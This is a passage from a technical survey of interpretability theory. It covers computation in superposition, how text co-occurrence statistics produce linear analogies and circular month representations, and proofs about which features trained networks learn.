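If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer has to read them through interference, which raises the required width to about √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Small errors can also grow from one layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction layers, which move each reading back toward 0 or 1. Such a network can imitate a deep logical circuit with n features per layer using about n^(2/3)·k² neurons per layer, for all but a negligible fraction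 of sparse inputs.

### Counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit in the other direction. They consider a fixed architecture whose parameters determine which task it performs. Each task needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the tasks the architecture can perform.

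The simplest example is putting a million features into a specified new order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that requires 2.3 million parameters, or a square matrix with about 1,500 neurons on each side.

The same argument applies to computing a specified list of n′ pairwise ANDs. With a constant number of square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per parameter, the network needs at least on the order of √(n′ log n′) neurons. The bound still holds if the network may fail on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, provided that share is below one half. A layer of d neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of d²/log d features in this sense, although it can store exponentially many.

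The limit applies to an architecture that must handle every task in the family. A single task may need much less. For example, leaving all the features in their original order requires no information about the order.

This is why the lower bound doesn't contradict the construction by Hänni and colleagues. Their construction always computes the same complete set of ANDs, and a separate readout selects each one afterwards, so the parameters don't have to record which ANDs to compute and the width doesn't include the readouts. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to produce the requested ANDs in the requested order. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width of the construction scales with √n, while the lower bound scales with √n′. For all pairs of 1,000 features, √n is about 32 and √n′ is about 707.

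They also give a construction that comes close to their limit, using on the order of √n′ · log n′ neurons. Its results are exact and still in superposition, so further layers can use them. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, and the network sends both of its inputs there. Features that appear in many ANDs need a different method. The basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing k of them multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log n, where k·2^k is 10,240 for k = 10.

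*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that Adler and Shavit reach their higher capacity by thresholding after each stage, while Hänni and colleagues work with approximate linear readouts. But exactness can't fully explain the different widths, because, as Shi and colleagues note, if a yes-or-no feature is read with an error below 1/2, a threshold at 1/2 recovers its exact value.

### ANDs that nobody trained

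The ANDs are also linearly readable from a sufficiently wide random layer. In a simplified version of the proof by Hänni and colleagues, with weights of +1 and −1 and no offsets, the readout for features 1 and 2 is the average output of the neurons whose weights on those features have the same sign, minus the average output of the neurons whose weights on them have opposite signs.

| Active features | Same signs, average output | Opposite signs, average output | Difference |
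|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is exactly the AND. Other active features add noise, which shrinks like 1/√d as the layer gets wider.

Hänni and colleagues take this as a sign that training could find such circuits, since a random network already contains a version of them. They also suggest this could explain Marks's 2024 finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. The XOR of two features is f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂), so it is linearly readable whenever the features and their AND are.

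Experiments that train small networks on ANDs have had varied results. Adler and Shavit's method sends both inputs of an AND to a shared set of neurons, and they report that later work with Dan Alistarh found this method in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains a layer and its readout on the all-pairs task and instead describes dense circuits.

### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

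A dispute about one toy model shows how hard it is to establish that a trained network computes in superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output fᵢ + ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix embedded the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose read the outputs. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLU terms.

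The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this, and all 100 functions seemed to share the neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, with typical inner products of about 0.03. The residual connection therefore returned each input with small amounts of the others mixed in, and the neurons could reduce the loss by correcting this. In effect, their target was

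ReLU(f) + Mf,

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network first trained with the mixing also returned to the obvious solution's loss as soon as they continued training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 strongest directions of the mixing.

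This is strong evidence that the original advantage didn't come from computing 100 ReLUs. The mechanism remains partly unexplained, because a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the trained network's full advantage.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the residual connection, leaving only ReLU(f) as the target, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly across the functions.

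Higher exponents on the error favour sharing because they penalise large errors more. For example, ignoring one of two functions might give errors of 1 and 0, while sharing might give two errors of 0.8. The squares add up to 1 and 1.28 respectively, so squared error favours ignoring one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, which favours sharing.

Each input had a code of five to seven neurons in the network, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the network used these codes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's code. The strongest output switched to the second input for every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for the obvious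 solution.

When a single input was active, the network produced only about 81% of the correct value, which limited interference with the other outputs. The codes resemble the random connections of Hänni and colleagues, but the task is simpler because each output depends on a single input and the network has only one layer of neurons.

Networks may not always need an unusual loss to learn to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which a trained network shared neurons while computing the absolute values of sparse features. That network had a ReLU on its outputs to remove negative interference. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained lacks one, which may be why squared error led it to ignore half of the functions. None of these experiments tested networks with many layers trained with cross-entropy,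 as language models are.

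## Do the statistics of text explain the lines, circles and clusters found in models?

Toy models of superposition usually have features that occur independently of one another, whereas words in real text are correlated. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and such patterns may determine how a network arranges its features. This theory is most complete for word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context. The best-known methods, word2vec and GloVe, learn these vectors only from how often words occur near each other. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is often close to the vector for "queen", so gender has roughly the same direction in the pairs "man" and "woman" and "king" and "queen".

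Most explanations start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words w and w′ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, w′) = log[P(w, w′)/(P(w)P(w′))].

It is zero for unrelated words and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for words that occur together twice as often as chance.

### A random walk through topics

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, derive word vectors from a model of how text arises. A topic vector c takes a slow random walk on the unit sphere in d dimensions. At each step it produces a word w with probability exp(c·v(w))/Z, where v(w) is the word's vector and Z is the normalizer. They assume the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which makes Z nearly the same for every topic.

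Two neighbouring words have almost the same topic, so the probability of the pair is the average of exp(c·(v(w) + v(w′)))/Z² over all topics. For a random topic, the inner product in the exponent is nearly normally distributed, which gives

log P(w, w′) ≈ |v(w) + v(w′)|²/2d − 2 log Z.

In the same way, log P(w) ≈ |v(w)|²/2d − log Z for a single word. Subtracting the terms for both single words leaves

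PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w)·v(w′)/d.

This doesn't yet produce analogies. For those, Arora and colleagues add an assumption that the inventors of GloVe had proposed, namely that for any third word x,

P(x | king)/P(x | queen) ≈ P(x | man)/P(x | woman).

Both ratios are near 1 if x is "food" and above 1 if x is "he". Taking logarithms and applying the PMI formula shows that "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have nearly the same inner product with every word vector, so the two differences are nearly equal.

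The approximation had an average error of 17% in embeddings that Arora and colleagues fitted to PMI on Wikipedia, and the best answer to an analogy is often only slightly closer than the second best. They argue that analogies can still be solved because the vocabulary supplies far more equations than unknowns. With 68,430 words and 300 dimensions, errors unrelated to the word vectors largely cancel, which multiplies the relative error by roughly √(300/68,430), or about 0.07.

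Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object to the assumption that word vectors are spread evenly. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Perfectly even word vectors would give the PMI matrix d equal eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia the eigenvalues vary widely. The error-cancelling step still works with some variation, since it only requires that no direction be much weaker than average. A more serious problem is that the random walk doesn't explain why the ratios for "king" and "queen" should match those for "man" and "woman".

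### Attributes that multiply

Korchinski and colleagues propose an explanation for the matching ratios. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together. Suppose that agreeing on gender multiplies it by 1.5, disagreeing multiplies it by 0.5, and royalty works the same way. "King" and "queen" disagree on gender but agree on royalty, so they occur together 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as often as they would by chance.

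The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If g = ±1 is a word's gender and r = ±1 its royalty, then

PMI = 0.55gg′ + 0.55rr′ + constant.

These are the inner products of vectors with coordinates 0.74g and 0.74r, plus a third coordinate for the constant, which is the same for every word. "King" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are therefore both (1.48, 0, 0). The result is exact for any number of attributes of any strength, provided the embedding has a dimension for each attribute and one for the constant.

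Without the logarithm, the ratio itself is

(1 + 0.5gg′)(1 + 0.5rr′) = 1 + 0.5gg′ + 0.5rr′ + 0.25(gr)(g′r′).

The last term adds a coordinate for the product of gender and royalty, an interaction like the one between shape and colour in the network of Yang and colleagues. This coordinate lowers the cosine between the two gender differences to 1/3. An embedding with three dimensions would drop this weakest term, and the cosine would return to 1. Fewer dimensions can make analogies more accurate because the interactions between attributes are weaker than the attributes themselves, so they are dropped first.

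Real attributes aren't independent, and most combinations of them have no word. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies still emerged after Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the possible words and added noise to the co-occurrences. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) instead uses words that paraphrase one another, and derives explicit error terms rather than an exact result.

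### What word2vec learns first

These arguments describe an ideal factorisation of the co-occurrence statistics. Word2vec instead trains its vectors by gradient descent, with far fewer dimensions than words. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solve a close approximation of this training. They replace the loss with its fourth-order expansion around zero and weight the word pairs so that each has equal influence. Training then fits the inner products of the word vectors, by least squares, to the matrix

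M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance, M is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. But for a pair that never occurs together, M is −2 while PMI is minus infinity, so a least-squares fit to PMI wastes most of its effort on such pairs.

Starting from very small random vectors, gradient descent learns the eigenvectors of M one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue down, until it has used every available dimension. For random starting vectors, Karkada and colleagues don't give a full proof, but they give a derivation that they expect can be made rigorous. Their tests used 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and two billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the accuracy on a standard set of analogies.

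| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Approximate loss, trained | 65.1% |
| M, factorised directly | 66.3% |
| PMI with negative values set to zero, factorised | 50.6% |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% |

The three strongest eigenvectors that word2vec learned corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. The difference vector between two related words, such as "went" and "going", combines a handful of strong eigenvectors, several of which concern history or change over time, with many weak ones. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference vectors within a relation look like one shared vector plus random noise. As training adds eigenvectors, it first captures more of the shared vector and later adds mostly noise.

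### Which relations become linear?

Analogy scores depend heavily on which relations the test includes. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe's reported accuracy was 75% on one set of analogies but below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark. Co-occurrence statistics evidently don't produce a direction for every relation.

Even a high score doesn't show that the differences are parallel. "Japan" plus "Paris" minus "France" counts as correct if "Tokyo" is the nearest word, however far away it is. Karkada and colleagues point out that extra dimensions also move the competing words further apart, so accuracy can stay high while the differences become less parallel.

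How often words occur together in text seems to partly determine whether language models represent the relation between them linearly. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two openly available models, for relations whose words often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations whose words rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive.

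The theories above don't predict a frequency threshold, because PMI and M measure how far a pair departs from chance, whatever its frequency. A threshold could come from limited data. Random variation in the number of times a pair occurs together is around 50% when that number is four, compared with 1% when it is 10,000.

But direct co-occurrence can't be the whole cause, at least in word embeddings. Korchinski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which analogies still held after the word pairs that exemplified them were removed from the training text. This fits their model, because "king" and "queen" also differ in how often they occur with thousands of other gendered words. Countries and capitals have many such indirect links, while the name of a chief executive may occur in few contexts. The frequency that Merullo and colleagues measured may partly be a proxy for these indirect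 links.

### Why months form a circle

Yes-or-no attributes produce lines and parallelograms, but they don't produce circles. Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these circles to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost only on the interval between them. January and March, for example, occur together about as often, relative to chance, as July and September.

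Let C(s) be the entry of M for two months that are s months apart. In the 12-by-12 matrix for the months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves:

1. Give month j the value cos(2πmj/12), a wave with m cycles per year.
2. Multiply these values by the matrix. The result for month i is the sum of C(s)·cos(2πm(i + s)/12) over all intervals s.
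3. Since C(s) = C(−s), the contributions from earlier and later months combine to λₘ·cos(2πmi/12), where λₘ is the sum of C(s)·cos(2πms/12). The matrix has only rescaled the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₘ.
4. The same holds for the sine wave, with the same eigenvalue.

A word's coordinates in the embedding are its entries in the eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. For m = 1, month i has coordinates proportional to cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12). These twelve points lie on a circle in calendar order.

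The circle dominates if C falls smoothly as the interval grows. If C halves with each month, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months six months apart, the eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles per year are about 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. The circle then accounts for 44% of the variance among the months, more than any other wave. The faster waves bend the circle out of its plane, which explains the saddle shape that researchers see in three dimensions.

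The proof assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly and that M has no negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia, about half the eigenvalues are negative, so Karkada and colleagues also prove a version that allows them. Using a decay curve fitted to Wikipedia, they predicted the shape and relative strengths of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

Karkada and colleagues also found the circle in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The word "May" lies off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves onto the circle over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The proof doesn't cover language models, although they cite evidence that these models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns.

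### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, so their co-occurrence matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues prove that if co-occurrence decays exponentially with the time between two years, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The years form an open curve with ripples, both in word embeddings and in Gemma. The curve for the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry.

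Places vary in two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the eigenvectors numerically. They assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them. The strongest predicted patterns vary slowly across the map, and word embeddings and Gemma show similar patterns. Gemma also showed an influence other than distance, since its strongest pattern for the states separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The researchers left that pattern out of the comparison.

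This also explains how a linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a curved representation. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line. For many evenly spaced points on a perfect circle, the best linear probe explains about 61% of the variance in position, because position jumps where the circle closes. Adding waves of two and three cycles raises this to about 83%, even though the resulting ripples make the curve look less linear. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of a probe that uses the r strongest directions falls at least as fast as 1/r in one dimension and 1/√r in two.

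### Months without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months occur with each other. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which made all month–month entries of M zero, and then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the deleted entries. The paper's summary describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment changed the co-occurrence statistics and not the text.

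The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more with winter months, and "beach", which occurs more with summer months. The time of year therefore affects a large part of the matrix. In the researchers' model of this effect, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. This depends on the embedding having a limited number of dimensions, because an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry would also reproduce the zeros.

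Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by keeping only the months and a small set of other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

### Interference that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that, unlike word embeddings, has to store more features than it has dimensions in a form that a decoder can recover. The paper takes the ReLU autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* and replaces its artificial features with 10,000 common words. Each input lists which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and the network has to reconstruct the list from a narrower layer.

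Interference can help when features are correlated. If two features always occur together, they can share one dimension without errors when both have weight 1/√2, as in the earlier solution. Half of each correct readout then comes from the feature itself and half from interference.

Weight decay favours this solution because its squared weights have a smaller sum. In the same example, they add up to 1, whereas storing the features in opposite directions and filtering the interference with a ReLU requires weights of +1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. In general, filtering requires each of the n feature directions to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. If all the variation in the features lies in d dimensions, the best linear autoencoder projects the input onto those dimensions, and its squared weights add up to exactly d. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions,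 the linear autoencoder's penalty is about a tenth of the penalty for filtering.

The projection reconstructs the input perfectly only if the data vary in no more than d dimensions. In that case, the network stores n named features but only d independent quantities, so this kind of superposition doesn't need sparsity. Word lists meet the condition only approximately, so some interference remains for the ReLU to remove.

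Prieto and colleagues first trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features that were correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in the toy model with uncorrelated features. With twelve, all the directions were perpendicular to each other.

In the text data, words formed clear clusters by topic, such as sports or proper names, when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay made them clear again. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

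The word "Beatles" illustrates both mechanisms. The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed a false reading.

Most words still need filtering despite helpful interference. In an 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues counted the overlapping words for which a decoder explained at least half the variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Words that the network reconstructed poorly also formed meaningful clusters, so a word's place in the right cluster doesn't show that the network represents it accurately.

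It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The autoencoder reconstructs words instead of predicting the next one, and the researchers chose its features. They found similar clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had already seen. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) still call it an open question whether networks mostly filter interference or use it.

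### Circles with a different cause

Some circles appear even though the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of inputs occurred only once, so no two numbers or cities appeared together unusually often. The first network still placed the numbers on circles, and a linear probe could recover a map of the cities from the second.

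The task explains the shape in these cases, because a network can compute relative positions by subtracting coordinates and do modular addition with sines and cosines. To test whether the networks used these values, the researchers removed either the directions that encode them or all other directions.

| Directions kept | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9% | 100% |
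| Only those for coordinates or waves | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| All except those | 22.4% | 3.1% |

A circle in a language model could therefore come from the statistics of text, from a computation that requires it, or from both. The circle of months plausibly comes from both, since a model also has to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

### What the circles refute

Engels and colleagues found circles in models, which Lee and colleagues count as evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis. Prieto and colleagues disagree, because their autoencoder produced a circle from twelve yes-or-no features that each had a single direction. Lee's and Prieto's groups differ largely on what counts as the feature.

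If the month of the year is treated as one feature with twelve possible values, it is a counterexample to the assumption that each feature has a single direction. On the circle, the step from January to February is exactly opposite to the step from July to August, so no fixed vector moves every month to the next. Adding a fixed steering vector would have different effects depending on the starting month. Doubling the vector for December gives a point outside the circle rather than more of December.

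Months arranged in a circle can still be read linearly. The two waves that make up the circle each have a direction, and a probe can read both. A linear classifier can also pick out any single month, because each point on a circle lies further out in its own direction than any other point does. The margin is small, since the neighbouring months reach 87% of the same value. A linear regression for "is it January?" would do much worse, explaining only 18% of the variance from the circle alone. In the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the months, but only by using dimensions outside the plane of the circle. The onion representations in small recurrent networks are stronger evidence against linear readability than these circles are.

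The co-occurrence matrix determines the two waves that replace "month" before anyone examines a model, so this account could have been wrong. If the months in Gemma had formed a line or an unordered cluster, that would have been evidence against it. Replacing "month" with two waves is therefore different from redescribing a feature until a linear probe works, which was the worry about "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

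## When can it be proved that training learns the features that generated the data?

To prove that a network has learned the right features, we have to know what they are. Theorists therefore invent the process that generates the data, and a common choice is the sparse-coding model:

x = Mz + noise.

Here x is an input with d dimensions. The columns M₁, …, Mₙ of the dictionary matrix M are the directions of n hidden features. The vector z lists how strongly each feature is present, and only about k of its entries are nonzero. Interpretability assumes the same kind of sum for activations, but here it describes the input. The network is given x but not M or z, and the question is whether training turns its neurons' weight vectors toward the columns of M.

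Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed the model in 1996 to describe vision. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) credits them with representing data as sparse combinations of columns from an overcomplete dictionary, which has more columns than dimensions. When such models are fitted to small image patches, their columns resemble the patterns that parts of the visual cortex respond to. Sparse codes have also helped model words with several meanings. In *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), Wen and Li cite both findings to defend the model, but they think a hierarchical version would suit real images better.

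### A vote among hidden features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, follow a network from random weights to the end of training on such data. Their dictionary has exactly as many features as dimensions (n = d), all perpendicular to one another. Features occur independently, about k at a time, with k below √d. An active feature has a strength between 1/√k and 1, with either sign. The label is a weighted vote,

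y = sign(c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ),

in which all the weights cᵢ have a similar size.

The network has one hidden layer with slightly more neurons than there are features. Each neuron computes

ReLU(w·x − b) − ReLU(−w·x − b),

which is zero unless w·x is above b or below −b. The network's output is the sum over all neurons. Gradient descent trains only the weight vectors w. Allen-Zhu and Li raise the threshold b by hand during the early part of training. They say the analysis also works for learned thresholds under one kind of strong noise, but they leave that proof out.

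Thresholds matter because the noise may be larger than the signal. Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 25, every active feature has strength 0.2, every cᵢ is +1 or −1, and the noise vector has length 2. Along any one feature's direction, the noise is about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.1 separates active features from absent ones. A linear classifier has to add up all 10,000 readings, which gives a total noise of about 2, while the active features together contribute only about 1.

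### How a neuron wins a feature

At the start of training, every neuron has a small random component along every feature. If σ is the standard deviation of these components, the largest squared component of most neurons is at most 2σ² log d. The proof relies on a few lucky neurons, which have exactly one squared component above 2.02σ² log d and all others below 2.01σ² log d. For d = 10,000, those limits correspond to components of 4.31 and 4.30 standard deviations in magnitude, so a lucky neuron's largest component may exceed its second largest by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

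This small lead grows because a neuron learns only from inputs that get past its threshold. Inputs that contain the favoured feature get past it more easily, and each one adds some of that feature to the weights. As the threshold rises, the neuron responds less and less to the features that lag behind. Allen-Zhu and Li call this winning a lottery ticket. With slightly more than d neurons, every feature is won by at least one neuron, which keeps it for the rest of training. The network's accuracy stays around 50% throughout this phase, so the features begin to form before the loss falls much.

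The theorem guarantees that on the order of d neurons each have a single dominant feature. The other neurons may have several large components, up to a fixed number. Some neurons may therefore mix unrelated features even though every feature has its own neuron, as in the accidental polysemanticity that Lecomte and colleagues described.

### The mixture that remains

Even the winners don't become pure. Up to scale and constants, a neuron that wins feature j ends up with the weights

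w ≈ cⱼMⱼ + (k/d) Σ cᵢMᵢ, with the sum running over all other features i.

The second part, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, comes from gradient descent. Each step multiplies inputs by their labels and adds the products to the weights. Since the label y is the sign of Σ cᵢzᵢ, these products have on average a positive component along Σ cᵢMᵢ. The mixture would therefore build up even if training started from the pure features.

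The mixture has almost no effect on ordinary inputs. In the example, k/d is 0.0025, and the mixture changes a neuron's reading by less than 0.01, compared with 0.2 for an active feature. But an attacker can add a vector of length 0.1 along −y Σ cᵢMᵢ, which changes each feature by 0.001. Through the mixture, the 10,000 changes add up to 0.025 in every neuron, and to about 0.6 across the 25 active neurons. The network's normal output is around 0.5, so the attack reverses most predictions. Without the mixture, the total change across the active neurons would be 0.025.

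Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training produces a network with nearly perfect accuracy on normal inputs but nearly zero accuracy under adversarial attacks, even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues had linked this vulnerability to superposition in their toy models. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, the feature directions are perpendicular and neurons outnumber features, so superposition can't be the cause. A second cause of the vulnerability would help explain why Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't consistently reduce superposition.

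### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training, starting from the ordinarily trained network, makes the network resist every change to the input up to a length slightly below 1/√k. The squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length. Most of each feature was therefore already in place, and adversarial training mainly has to remove the mixture.

The theorem does not show that the final weights equal the columns of M. It applies to any method of generating attacks, including poor ones that leave part of the mixture undetected. With a good method, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude only that the mixture must no longer affect the output.

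They also trained ResNet-34, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 93.9% on normal images and 0.0% on attacked ones. Further adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images to 65.5% and raised it on attacked ones to 42.2%. In a smaller network, AlexNet, sparse combinations of the first-layer features after adversarial training could rebuild photographs using about 4% of the features or fewer. This result supports the sparse-coding model for images, at least at the first layer.

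### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning doesn't use labels. The network receives two versions of the same input, called views, and training makes their representations similar to each other and different from those of other inputs. Wen and Li study this for sparse-coding data in which the noise has a much larger norm than the feature part.

If the two views are identical, the representation of x becomes almost the same as the representation of its noise alone. Every input has its own noise but shares each of its features with many others, so noise distinguishes inputs better than features do. Wen and Li give one view a random half of the input's coordinates and the other view the remaining half. The noise in the two halves is independent, but each feature is spread across all coordinates and so appears in both. They prove that, with this change, every feature gets some neurons that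 respond mainly to it, while the noise hardly affects the representation.

The features and the noise both helped generate the data. Whether the network learned the features or the noise depended on what the views had in common, so the data alone didn't determine what it learned.

### One direction for five patterns

Labels can also lead a network to learn something other than the individual features. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) studies a task in which the label depends only on how many of certain relevant patterns an input contains, for example whether that number is odd. Background patterns don't affect the label, and each may appear in up to half of all inputs, so the data need not be sparse.

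Shi, Wei and Liang prove that two gradient steps are enough to turn the hidden neurons toward the sum of the relevant patterns. They simulated 100 patterns, five of them relevant, in 500 dimensions. A classifier trained on the hidden layer was right about 52% of the time after the first step and about 100% after the second, when the neurons' cosine similarity with the sum exceeded 0.99. If the alignment were exact, the hidden layer would contain only the number of relevant patterns present, and no probe could recover which ones they were.

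In *Feature Purification*, the label also depends on a sum, yet the neurons learn single features. Noise in the inputs favors this separation, but the theorem also covers inputs without noise, so the difference more likely comes from how training starts. Shi, Wei and Liang set the penalty on the weights so that the first step cancels the random initial values and leaves only the gradient, which points in nearly the same direction for every neuron. A neuron that starts out more aligned with one pattern therefore loses that advantage.

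They also prove two limits on other approaches. First, a linear model on features chosen before seeing the data, which is in effect what lazy training uses, needs a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of relevant patterns. Second, if every pattern appears independently half the time and the labels are odd-or-even, no single pattern correlates with the label. Almost all common methods, including stochastic gradient descent, would then need an infeasible number of steps to do noticeably better than guessing.

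### Two features where one is enough

A dataset may contain more useful features than a network needs to minimize the loss. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives each class two features, such as a car's wheels and headlights. Most images show both, but a small fraction μ show mainly one.

They prove that a trained network classifies every training image correctly but learns only one of the two features for nearly every class. The random initial weights affect which one it learns. Once that feature is strong enough to classify the images that show both, those images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Too few images remain for the network to learn the second feature, and it memorises them from their noise. It misclassifies about half of the new images that show only one feature, so its error on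 new images is close to μ/2.

The network could have represented both features. The average output of several networks trained from different random weights draws on nearly all the features, and a single network of the same design learns both features of each class when trained to match that average. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One type of network reached 76.4% accuracy alone, an average of ten reached 81.1%, and a single network trained to match that average reached 79.0%.

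Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can therefore contain different features. This is compatible with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which relates models that make the same predictions. These networks make different predictions on images that show only one feature, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The four proofs rest on the following conditions.

| | *Feature Purification* | Wen and Li | Shi, Wei and Liang | Allen-Zhu and Li, two features per class |
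|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | n = d, perpendicular | n far below d, perpendicular | n at most d, perpendicular | Two features per class, perpendicular |
| Active features | About k, below √d | A handful | Up to half of the background patterns | One or two strong, a few weak |
| Noise | Can exceed the signal | Far exceeds the signal | None in the inputs | Random noise and traces of other features |
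| Network | One hidden layer, paired ReLUs | One layer, paired ReLUs | One hidden layer, ReLU capped at 1 | One hidden convolutional layer, smoothed ReLU |
| Loss | Logistic | Contrastive | Hinge | Cross-entropy |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, thresholds raised by hand | Stochastic gradient descent, thresholds set by hand | Gradient descent, settings changed between stages | Gradient descent |
| What neurons learn | Single features plus a mixture | Single features | The sum of the relevant patterns | One of two features for nearly every class |

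### Labels that depend on a few directions

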